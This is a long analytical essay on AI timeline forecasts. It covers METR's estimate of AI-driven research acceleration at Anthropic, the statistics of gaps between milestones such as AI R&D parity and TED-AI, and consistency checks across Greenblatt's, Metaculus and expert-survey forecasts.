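It is even harder to estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused, and METR's figure of 80% is tentative. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's higher productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

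Seeing the evidence that Anthropic redacted might not settle these questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

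Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI measured its own progress in a similar way and found only a small increase in the rate, although many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that AIs do much worse on real research work than on benchmarks. The length of task that AIs could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would suggest.

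Anthropic may be ahead of the others, but its figures and OpenAI's come from different models and data, so the contrast doesn't show which company's measurement better reflects progress towards SAR. Such comparisons may become less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

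### Filtering the simulations

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's report implied an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7. Attributing 80% of the extra growth to AI gives about the same figure if the overall acceleration was 1.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72), but only 1.3 if it was 1.4, the figure that includes other companies' models.

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 also takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour.

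They then kept only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026. This is the same method as keeping runs in which AC arrives in mid-2028, but it conditions on the pace of research instead of a milestone's date, so it updates A and G together. The median date for SAR in these runs was February 2027, about three months after the group published the exercise.

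Adding a second condition, an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, made the forecast later, even though 1.2 is also evidence that AI was speeding up research. Together, the two values determine how quickly the effect was growing. The extra pace rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. Most runs selected on the November value alone had started lower and grown faster, so they reached SAR sooner.

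A higher estimate for May would therefore delay the forecast further, if the November figure stayed the same. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now, so the early values are hard to estimate. Zvi points out that in a process like this, small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the dates dramatically.

The group compared the filtered model with several simpler extrapolations.

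| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on research per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

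The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes further automation, which speeds up the months before SAR, and because its runs usually start with better research taste. In the median case, the AIs of September 2026 already had the taste of a median human researcher.

We can check that last assumption against current evidence. Anthropic's researchers mainly use the models as assistants, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AIs could still have a median researcher's taste, because the most important contributions may come from the best researchers. But if they had that much taste, and could also work faster and in greater numbers than people, I would expect them to be running more projects by themselves. Their limited role is a reason to suspect that some of the filtered runs match the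 measured acceleration for the wrong reasons.

### When the model had called the evidence unlikely

The three forecasters had updated their forecasts less than three months before, in August. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 or more in November. If that forecast used 10,000 simulations, fewer than 400 would have reached that acceleration by then, and a second condition would leave even fewer.

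Running more simulations would fix the shortage of runs, but it wouldn't make the extreme runs more reliable, which is the larger problem. Modellers usually choose their assumptions with the middle of the distribution in mind. The fastest few per cent of runs are fast because several uncertain settings all took extreme values, and modellers may not have considered carefully whether those values make sense together. A forecaster who keeps only the runs that match a surprising measurement is relying on this part of the model.

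The surprise is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the model is basically right, and the observation had a 3% chance if the model is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. The probability that the model is right then falls from 90% to 47%. The filtered dates are correct only if the model is right, so they should now get less than half the weight.

Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had been wrong, including poor parameter values and faults in its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The group had reported earlier, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, that improvements to the modelling since AI 2027 had moved its median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence had.

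Agreement between methods is not much protection either. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* set the requirement for AC in three ways, based on time horizons, programmer speed-up and company revenue. All three gave similar dates for AC, and the group found this somewhat encouraging as a sign that the forecast was robust. But all three fed into the same model of how automation speeds up research, and the surprise came in that model. Most of November's extrapolations likewise depend on data from one company.

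The measurement could also be wrong. A filter set at 1.7 gives little weight to the possibility that the true figure is much lower. Suppose a forecaster's median for AI-driven acceleration was 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. This median is realistic, since Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 90% interval and the same relative uncertainty applies to the AI-driven part, combining the forecast with a measurement of 1.7 gives about 1.4. The forecaster would then attribute most of the difference between 1.25 and 1.7 to METR's figure being too high.

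This correction has its own weakness, because it relies on the earlier forecast, which the measurement has just given reason to doubt. The more a forecaster trusts the model, the more they should doubt the measurement, and vice versa. Filtering at 1.7 and then reading off the dates means trusting both. It would be better to weight each simulation by how well it fits METR's uncertain estimate, and to keep some probability for explanations outside the model.

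The expected gap also depends on why research has sped up. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two explanations: AI has become good at research in general, or it mainly speeds up work a computer can check. The median gap is six months under the first explanation and two and a half years under the second, each with a log spread of 0.6. The chance of a gap shorter than a year is 88% under the first and 6% under the second, or 47% overall. A forecaster who used only the filtered simulations, and so accepted the first explanation, would give 88%.

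## A worked case: from AI R&D parity to TED-AI

Greenblatt's forecast is a good test of these methods because it includes a median gap as well as the dates. He published it in the Redwood Research post on 6 April 2026, and had formed most of his views in February.

| Quantity | Greenblatt's figure |
|---|---|
| Median date for AI R&D parity | Early 2031 |
| Chance of parity by the end of 2028 | 30% |
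| Chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 | About 26% |
| Difference between the medians for parity and TED-AI | About 3.5 years |
| Median gap from parity to TED-AI, if parity comes before 2035 | About 1.75 years |

The first and fourth rows put his median for TED-AI in the second half of 2034.

Greenblatt had given full automation a 15% chance by the end of 2028. He nearly doubled it after AIs did much better than he expected on large software tasks whose results a computer can easily check. In his own tests, AIs did between three and twelve months' worth of useful work on two software projects. On a hard AI research problem, their progress was worth between a few days and a little over a week of work, limited mostly by how bad they were at finding ideas and choosing between them. He thinks this kind of judgement is improving much more slowly than AIs' general ability to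 carry out tasks. Since AIs could reach parity with poor judgement but would need better judgement to reach TED-AI, the evidence that moved his dates is more informative about A than about G.

He attributes the difference between 3.5 and 1.75 years to skew. He addresses correlation only in a footnote, where he writes that he would expect a smaller gap if parity came in mid-2028, but he doesn't say how much smaller.

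### How much skew can explain

We can check the explanation by rebuilding the forecast with lognormal distributions, counting time from the start of 2026. This is only an illustration, since Greenblatt didn't say he used lognormals. If A has a median of 5 years and a log spread of 1.1, parity has a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, close to his 30%.

If G has a median of 1.75 years and a log spread of 1.3, and is independent of A, the median of B is 8.5 years, which is 3.5 years after the median of A. Skew alone can therefore produce both of Greenblatt's figures, but only if the gap is very uncertain, with an 80% chance of lasting between four months and a little over nine years. With a log spread of 1, the medians would be only 3 years apart.

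But a correlated forecast can produce the same two figures. The 1.75-year gap applies only if parity comes before 2035, which excludes the latest 30% of dates in this model. If later dates go with longer gaps, the median gap over all futures must be longer than 1.75 years. It is 2.4 years at a correlation of 0.5 (between the logarithms, as in all the figures below). The correlation also reduces how much the difference of medians overstates the gap, and the two effects nearly cancel. The medians of A and B are still 3.5 years apart at a correlation of 0.5, and 3.3 years apart at 0.8.

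The contrast between 3.5 and 1.75 years gives almost no evidence about whether the parity date A and the gap G are correlated, though it seems like the most informative part of the forecast. The forecast for the early years gives more evidence, because TED-AI can arrive by 2028 only if parity comes early and the gap is short.

### The yearly probabilities

Greenblatt's post included yearly probabilities for each milestone. A machine-written summary of it, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, gives parity a 7% probability by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. It gives TED-AI 4%, 12% and 19% by the same dates.

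The summary is unreliable. It puts the median for TED-AI in mid-2032, about a year and a half after parity, but the post itself gives a gap of 3.5 years. Redwood Research's post gives mid-2032 as Cotra's median for AI production parity, so the summary may have attached that date to the wrong milestone. Greenblatt also told a reader that his median for TED-AI is similar to his median for a milestone he dates to late 2034, which is consistent with the post but not with the summary.

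The yearly figures have more support. The 30% for parity matches the post. The summary puts Automated Coder ahead of parity in all three years, which a reader of the original forecast also noticed. But the text of the post doesn't confirm the 19% for TED-AI, so anything that depends on it is provisional.

The table compares those figures with three versions of the lognormal forecast. In each version, G has a log spread of 1.3 and a median of 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035.

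| | TED-AI by end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap correlation 0 | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| Gap correlation 0.5 | 2% | 8% | 16% |
| Gap correlation 0.8 | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| Machine-written summary | 4% | 12% | 19% |

If the 19% is right, A and G are strongly correlated in Greenblatt's forecast, with a correlation of at least 0.8 assuming the lognormal form. With skew but no correlation, the model puts TED-AI at 12%, a bit over a third of its 32% for parity, whereas 19% is nearly two-thirds of Greenblatt's 30% for parity.

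The same fraction in earlier years also suggests that gaps depend on A. If they didn't, TED-AI would be rare at first compared with parity, because few gaps would have had time to end. In the independent model, the chance that TED-AI has arrived, given that parity has, is 11% at the end of 2026, 25% a year later and 38% a year after that. In the summary's figures, it is 57%, 63% and 63%. Rounding could move the 57% by about ten points, but not down to 11%.

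The high fractions imply a correlation between A and G even if a single system often reaches both milestones at once. If that happened in around 60% of futures whatever the date of parity, the median gap would be close to zero, but Greenblatt's is 1.75 years. The two milestones would have to arrive together mainly in futures where parity comes early, which would make A and G correlated.

Three years of probabilities cover only the earliest 30% of dates for parity. They could fit either a correlation of 0.8 across the whole forecast or one that is strong for very early dates and weak for later ones, as in a Clayton copula.

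### Robots and the order of milestones

Greenblatt's forecast for another milestone, which he calls "AI stack + conflict parity", also shows how he connects dates and gaps, and it doesn't depend on the 19%. This milestone applies the parity test to everything involved in maintaining and improving AI systems and in winning wars, including mining, construction and manufacturing. Reaching it therefore requires large numbers of robots, or some new technology that does the same work, but not AIs as capable as TED-AI. His median is late 2034.

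A reader asked Greenblatt why he thought TED-AI was more likely than this milestone in the early years but less likely later. He answered that a short timeline to TED-AI tends to come with a fast takeoff, so AIs reach TED-AI before anyone has built the robots. On a long timeline with a slow takeoff, industry has time to build up before TED-AI arrives.

The two probability curves could cross like this for other reasons, since building factories takes years whatever happens in AI research. But Greenblatt gave the correlation as his reason, so he seems to have used it in setting his numbers as well as mentioning it in the footnote. He added that his views on the order of these milestones might change a lot with more thought, because few people have analysed how quickly industry could grow.

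His post also contains both of the usual reasons for a positive correlation. He expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, as production reaches its limits or investment levels off. He attributes his long timelines to many factors that could each cause delays, and some of these could continue to slow research after parity.

### From parity to full automation

Full automation follows parity much sooner than TED-AI does. Greenblatt gives parity a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and full automation a 26% chance, so if parity has arrived by then, there is an 87% chance that full automation has too. If the summary's figures are right and TED-AI can't come before full automation, the 30% divides into three parts: a 4% chance that the leading company has reached only parity by the end of 2028, a 7% chance that it has fully automated AI R&D but doesn't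 have TED-AI, and a 19% chance that it has reached all three milestones.

On the summary's figures, the chance of parity rises by 11 points during 2028, or about one point a month. The 4-point difference between 26% and 30% therefore implies a gap of four to five months if the gap is the same in every future. If the gap is instead lognormal with a log spread of 1.3 and independent of A, its median must be only about two months, because a few long gaps account for much of the difference.

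Either answer is short considering how much stricter full automation is than parity. For full automation to follow parity within a few months, AIs must be improving very fast by then, or humans' remaining advantages must disappear at about the same time. This may well be what Greenblatt believes about an early parity. But both probabilities are for the end of 2028, so it would be a mistake to assume the same gap if parity arrives in 2040.

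The figures are also too rough to support much precision. Greenblatt wrote "perhaps 26%", and had moved towards longer timelines in the week before he published. He argued that rounding his numbers to the nearest 5% or 10% would probably make them slightly worse, though he expected to change them on further thought.

### If parity arrives in mid-2028

If parity arrives in mid-2028, the date in Greenblatt's footnote, A is 2.5 years, half its median. At a gap correlation of 0.5, the conditional gap formula gives a slope of 0.5 × 1.3 / 1.1, or 0.59. Halving A therefore multiplies the median gap by 0.5^0.59, or about 0.66.

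The 0.66 is a fraction of the median gap over all futures, which is 2.4 years at this correlation. Multiplying the two gives a gap of 1.6 years. Greenblatt's 1.75 years is the median only for futures in which parity comes before 2035, so it already includes part of the effect of an early A. Multiplying it by 0.66 would count that part twice and give too short a gap, less than 1.2 years.

The expected gap is therefore smaller than 1.75 years, as the footnote says, but only by about two months. TED-AI's median date would be early 2030, about two years earlier than if the 3.5-year difference of medians were added to mid-2028.

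The table shows how the median gap depends on the correlation and the condition. In every column, the median gap is 1.75 years for parity before 2035, because Greenblatt gave that figure.

| What we know about parity | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in mid-2028 | 1.75 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| Arrives before 2029 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Arrives before 2031 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
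| Arrives before 2035 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Arrives before 2046 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 1.75 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

If parity arrives in mid-2028, the correlation makes little difference to the estimated gap, because we know the median gap for parity before 2035 and mid-2028 is not an extreme date within that group. The 2035 cutoff matters more. Quoting Greenblatt's gap as 1.75 years without "before 2035" would understate his median over all futures by about eight months at a correlation of 0.5, and by a year at 0.8.

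The correlation has a larger effect on how long the gap might last. If parity arrives in mid-2028 and the correlation is 0.5, the gap has an 80% chance of lasting between about four and a half months and nearly seven years. With a correlation of 0.8, that range is about six months to four years.

All these figures depend on the log spread of 1.3, the value that puts the medians 3.5 years apart. Greenblatt could have had a differently shaped distribution in mind, such as one with a good chance of a gap of a few months and a small chance of a gap of decades. In that case the median after an early parity could fall much further than it does in the table, because an early date might rule out most of the slow futures.

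### Forecasts since April

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt's median for full automation was about January 2032, and his 25th percentile was July 2028. Later that year he changed them to about January 2034 and July 2030. The 26% he gave in April 2026 puts the 25th percentile near the end of 2028 again.

Other forecasters had similar dates that spring. Cotra's median for parity was early 2030, about a year before Greenblatt's. Greenblatt described his forecasts for Automated Coder and TED-AI as close to Lifland's, but earlier for Automated Coder and later for TED-AI, so his gap between the two was longer.

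METR's November report on Anthropic made these forecasts out of date. As Zvi notes, it found a much larger speed-up this year than Greenblatt had expected. Greenblatt doesn't seem to have published new dates for parity or TED-AI since then, but his dates would probably be earlier now than they were in the spring. He helped with the modelling for *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), which calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra presents this as a naive extrapolation, and Greenblatt's help with the modelling doesn't mean that he shares the forecast.

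METR's result also gives a rough idea of how far away parity is. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer from the report, then going back to 2020-era AI would cut Anthropic's pace by about 41%. Anthropic would have reached parity if it could fire all its human researchers and programmers and keep at least 59% of its current pace. It almost certainly could not, since its researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. Parity gets closer as AI speeds up research further, because the company would lose more by giving it up, and as AIs learn to work alone, because it would lose less by firing the humans.

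Several people published much shorter forecasts within two weeks of the report. Lifland's median for SAR moved from around 2030 to 2027. Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, as Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

Not everyone changed their forecast as much. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones describes a consensus, even among people who worry about AI takeover, that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Naam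 rejects the short forecasts altogether.

These revisions could reflect an earlier A, a shorter G or both. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updates strongly towards AI research being automated soon, which would bring A forward. He updates only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence, which would shorten G. That acceleration depends on whether AI's improvement of itself would keep speeding up even with a fixed amount of computing power.

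The spring figures suggest that an earlier A could account for most of the change in the forecasts for TED-AI. On the summary's numbers, parity had a 12% chance of arriving during 2027, and TED-AI had a 12% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Cases where parity arrived by the end of 2026 make up 4 to 7 percentage points of the TED-AI figure. That leaves 5 to 8 points for cases where both arrive in 2027. So if parity arrives in 2027, TED-AI has a 42–67% chance of arriving by the end of that year.

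This is very close to the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 that the AI Futures Project gave in November. Someone who held the spring forecast and then became convinced that parity would arrive in 2027 would have reached roughly the same probability for TED-AI without changing their mind about how the gap depends on the date. With no correlation, the same person would have reached only 16%. The comparison has weaknesses because it relies on the machine-written summary and the two groups of forecasters may not mean quite the same thing by TED-AI. The November group also forecast SAR, a stricter milestone than parity, and called it likely but not certain in 2027. If they thought parity might also arrive after 2027, they must have expected somewhat shorter gaps than the spring forecast implies.

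## Checking other published forecasts for consistency

Greenblatt published a median gap alongside the median dates, so readers can compare them. The numbers in other forecasts often come from different people, pages or years, and a reader who finds that they don't fit together has to work out whether anyone made a mistake.

### A checking procedure

Before calling two forecasts inconsistent, it is worth checking:

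1. when people made each forecast, and whether each figure is a median, a mean or a single most likely date;
2. whether the same people answered both questions;
3. whether the gap starts and ends at the same milestones as the date forecasts;
4. whether anyone added or subtracted medians;
5. what each forecast assumes, such as that A arrives before some year or that governments don't slow AI down;
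6. how far A and B each moved when the forecasters last revised them.

Published forecasts are comparable only if they use the same statistic and were made at the same time. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with its new medians, which exaggerated how much the forecasters had changed their minds. Mixing forecasts from different months can also mislead. In April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for TED-AI. By January 2026, the TED-AI median had moved to January 2035. Subtracting the old coder date from the new TED-AI date gives a gap of about five years, although Lifland's April 2025 medians were only one year apart.

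If the figures still disagree after these checks, the remaining question is whether any joint distribution could produce all of them. If one could, the forecasts don't contradict each other, though they may still be unwise.

### Metaculus

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the online forecasting platform Metaculus when the first weak AGI (artificial general intelligence) would be created. Another Metaculus question covers the date of the first general AI system. A third, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Metaculus, 2021), is about the time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI.

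At some point between 2022 and 2024, the medians for the two dates were 57 months apart, but the median answer to the gap question was 26 months. The table compares those figures with later ones, the most recent of which Metaculus showed between July and October 2026.

| When | Weak AGI | General AI | Difference of medians (months) | Gap question (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | April 2026 | January 2031 | 57 | 26 |
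| Early 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | 57 | 42 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 33 |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 | 28 |

The discrepancy has shrunk from 31 months to 10, but the current figure depends on the source. In early September 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project blog quoted Metaculus's median for AGI as February 2033, more than two years later than the date in the last row. The reader may have used a different question or a figure from a different day.

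The milestones don't match. Among other things, a general AI system has to assemble a model Ferrari, solve interview-level programming problems and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions to unmask it. Superintelligent AI has to match the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including professional sport, or be able to learn to do so within a week. This is much harder, so the answer to the gap question should be longer than the gap between the two dated milestones. The mismatch makes the discrepancy harder to explain.

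The forecasters differ too. About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI and only 357 have forecast the gap, so at least 1,500 people influenced the date forecast but not the gap forecast. Some answers are probably stale, because people forget to update questions they answered years ago. Only 25 forecasters joined the gap question between October 2025 and the latest figures, while the difference between the dates fell by 30 months.

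The latest answers would be consistent even if one person had given them all. The 75th percentiles are November 2029 for weak AGI and 117 months for the gap. Each has a 25% chance of being exceeded, so there is at least a 50% chance that neither is exceeded and superintelligent AI arrives by August 2039. General AI should have arrived by then as well, so its median can't be later than August 2039. It also can't be earlier than the median for weak AGI, September 2027. Any median between those dates, including November 2030, is consistent with the other answers.

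That test is very weak because it allows any relationship between A and G. A stricter test assumes lognormal distributions that roughly match the published quartiles and, for now, treats general and superintelligent AI as the same milestone. Under these assumptions, the latest figures give a difference of medians of about 50 months if A and G are independent and about 40 months if the gap correlation is 0.5. The published difference of 38 months is consistent with a forecaster believing in a moderately strong correlation.

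But the same calculation for October 2025 gives nearly 70 months under independence, about what Metaculus showed. The weak-AGI quartiles for that month aren't available, so this calculation uses the relative spread from earlier in the year. Forecasters probably revised the dates without revising the gap, since it is hard to believe that they went from thinking A and G were unrelated to thinking they were strongly related in under a year. Allowing for the higher bar makes October's figures even harder to reconcile, because the gap to general AI must then be shorter than 33 months, and independence would no longer produce a 68-month difference.

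So skew can account for a discrepancy of the size people noticed, but that doesn't show that it did. For planning, the direct forecast of the gap is the better starting point because it at least addresses the gap itself, though it is extremely uncertain. In mid-2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the gap would be under about eight months and a 12% chance that it would be over fifty years.

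### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The discrepancy is much larger in the 2023 expert survey, where the medians for two closely related milestones are 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the first milestone arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

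Doing a job means doing its tasks, so machines that meet the first definition should also meet the second, or be very close to it. The occupation date should therefore be about the same as the task date, or earlier. Someone who had both definitions in mind would have little reason to put the dates 69 years apart.

Secondhand descriptions can hide this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) correctly lists the difference as an effect of framing, but describes the earlier milestone as machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Progress from that milestone to machines that carry out all professions to a higher standard could plausibly take decades, so a reader who relied on the description might mistake the 69 years for a real forecast of the gap.

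The raw answers depended a lot on how the question was worded. The surveyors asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the milestone was within a given number of years.

| Median answer | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
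| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For the task milestone, the date with a 50% chance is 20 years away under the first wording and 40 under the second. The milestone is the same, so the 20-year difference comes entirely from the wording. Adamczewski found the same pattern for retail sales jobs. Under one wording, the median answer was a 50% chance of automation by 2043, but under the other, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year as the date with a 50% chance.

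It is less clear why the word "occupation" produces such late dates. It may make people think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate, such as surgery, or of everything a job involves besides its listed tasks. Some respondents may therefore actually expect part of the gap. But Adamczewski treats the two questions as alternative ways of asking about full automation and combines them into a single forecast with a median of 2073. On that reading, the 69-year gap is a measure of how unreliable the answers are.

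Other percentiles give very different gaps. In Adamczewski's version of the earlier analysis, which puts the occupation median at 2110, the 20th percentiles are 20 years apart and the 80th percentiles are 733 years apart. Means would not be useful, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000.

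The task median was also 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved by 13 years between surveys one year apart. A reader who took the first milestone from one survey and the second from the other would accidentally add 13 years to the gap or subtract 13 years from it.

### Adding medians in practice

People also add gaps together to get a date. Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast, published with AI 2027, divided the path from saturating RE-Bench to a superhuman coder into a series of gaps. Lifland, Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch each gave a set of estimates. A reader added up the medians in each set and got totals between 30 and 75 months.

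The error in such a total depends on how strongly the gaps are correlated. Suppose there are six gaps, each lognormal with a median of 6 months and a log spread of 1. The medians add up to 36 months. If the gaps are independent, the median total is about 53 months, nearly 50% more. If the logarithms of every pair of gaps have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic simulated the gaps with a positive correlation, so the smaller error is the better guide. Correcting for an error of that size would raise 30 to 75 months to roughly 37 to 94.

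The reader's sum also isn't calendar time, because the estimates described how long each step would take at the default pace of research. It leaves out the speed-up from AI doing part of the work and the slower growth in compute and human labour that the forecasters expected after 2028. If AI doubled the average pace, a 45-month total would take under two years. The sum could therefore underestimate the work but still overestimate the calendar time.

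Adding the most likely length of each gap is worse. If a gap has a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 months and a log spread of 1, its most likely length is 2.2 months. Six of these lengths add up to 13 months, but the most likely total for six independent gaps is around 40 months. Anyone who writes a scenario by repeatedly choosing the most likely time for the next event will tend to make the whole scenario too fast, even if every step looks reasonable.

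In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland describes getting an April 2025 median for TED-AI by adding a year to the median for a superhuman coder. This is fine if the year was a direct judgement about how far apart the medians should be. If it was a median gap, the result is probably too early. Suppose A has a median of 5 years and a log spread of 1, and G has a median of 1 year and a log spread of 1.3. The medians for A and B should then be about two years apart if A and G are independent, and one year apart only if they are perfectly correlated. With any positive correlation, the error is at most about a year, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the date but as large as the median gap.

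### What the 2026 revisions imply

When forecasters revise both dates, the sizes of the two changes give some information about how the forecasters think the dates are related. The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their medians for AC about a year and a half earlier in the first months of the year, with Lifland's going from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved by about as much, so the difference between the medians barely changed.

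Under the common-speed model, the gap should have shrunk. If Lifland had decided only that everything was going faster, the time left until AC would have fallen by 28%, from about 5.8 years to 4.2. The same percentage cut to the time left until TED-AI would have moved its median about 2.4 years earlier. For Kokotajlo, whose two dates were closer together, the same reasoning gives 1.8 years, which is too close to 1.5 to distinguish because the published figure is rounded.

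The forecasts for TED-AI didn't move further because most of the forecasters' new evidence was about coding. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's went to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that AC requires, which brings A forward but is little evidence about what comes afterwards. Evidence of this kind should shorten A more than G. The difference of medians can therefore stay unchanged even if the gap correlation is positive, as long as the forecasters thought they had learned more about coding than about AI progress in general.

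The gap seems to have grown in August. Kokotajlo's AC median moved earlier again, to November 2027, but a reader of the AI Futures Project blog noticed that his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. A two-point drop means little by itself, but an earlier AC should have raised the probability if nothing else had changed. The group had just added training runs to its model, which slowed takeoff.

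In August, the group also settled on assuming the fastest technically feasible progress. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasters hadn't thought much about the issue before then, though some had already been assuming no deliberate slowdown. For the others, the new assumption could account for part of any change in their forecasts between April and August.

The same reader found an actual contradiction in Kokotajlo's August medians, which were December 2028 for SAR and November 2028 for TED-AI. If TED-AI can't come before SAR, its median can't be earlier either, whatever the correlation. The manual adjustment is a likely cause. Kokotajlo sped up takeoff after AC and published the adjusted dates for AC, TED-AI and ASI, but may not have adjusted the SAR date in the same way.

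Halstead used a method that avoids this problem. The model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which Halstead thought too confident and reduced to 60% and 80%. To get a matching forecast for TED-AI, he reweighted the simulations so that their AC dates followed the new distribution. Simulations with AC after January 2035 count nearly twice as much as before, and those with AC before 2030 count about 14% less. Each simulation keeps its gap, so TED-AI can't come before AC, and the new forecast preserves any link between late AC dates and long gaps.

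In January, Lifland adjusted the model's forecasts, moving AC about 1.5 years later and TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier. Together, these changes reduced the difference between the medians by about three years.

By November, Lifland and colleagues thought SAR would likely arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These figures don't show that they now expected a shorter gap, because the chance of TED-AI relative to that of SAR may have barely changed since August. One of the three methods behind Kokotajlo's August forecast put the 10th percentile for SAR at April 2027 and the median at November 2028, which implies roughly a 30% chance by the end of 2027. His 23% for TED-AI is about three-quarters of that. If "likely" in November meant about 70%, the midpoint of the TED-AI range, 50%, is a little under three-quarters of the SAR figure.

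If SAR comes earlier in 2027, TED-AI has longer to arrive before the year ends, so that fraction should have risen even if the gaps didn't change. But the August fraction is probably too high, because the 23% includes Kokotajlo's faster takeoff and the 30% doesn't. Since "likely" is also undefined, the published numbers are compatible with a gap that shrank, stayed the same or grew slightly. An earlier SAR is enough to explain most of the rise in TED-AI's probability.

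### Correlation across forecasters

The most bullish forecasters often expect both an earlier first milestone and a shorter gap. At the start of 2026, for example, Kokotajlo had an earlier median for AC than Lifland, and his medians for AC and TED-AI were about a year apart, compared with nearly three years for Lifland.

This pattern doesn't show whether any individual forecaster thinks A and G are correlated. Suppose two forecasters both think they are independent. The bullish one has medians of 2 years for A and 9 months for G, and the cautious one has medians of 6 years for A and 3 years for G, all with log spreads of 0.8. If A arrives early, neither changes their forecast of the gap.

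Pooling the two forecasts with equal weight gives a correlation of 0.37 between the logarithms of A and G, although the correlation is zero in each forecast alone. This happens because the bullish forecaster supplies most of the early dates and most of the short gaps. Mixing scenarios has the same effect.

The correlation is useful to someone who doesn't know which forecaster to believe. If A arrives at year 2, the probability that the bullish forecaster is right rises from 50% to 72%, and the expected gap falls from 2.6 years to 1.9. This update is justified only if being right about A makes the bullish forecaster more likely to be right about G, and not if the two disagree about A for an unrelated reason, such as one using a looser definition of the milestone.

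Pooling forecasts by taking the median answer to each question separately, as a reader does with the Metaculus figures, loses the information about which dates each person paired with which gaps. It also hides how much people disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 survey, the middle half of experts gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. For the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, many answers were close to zero and many others were close to 100%. Averaging the probabilities keeps that disagreement in the combined forecast, while taking their median produces a narrower and more confident one.

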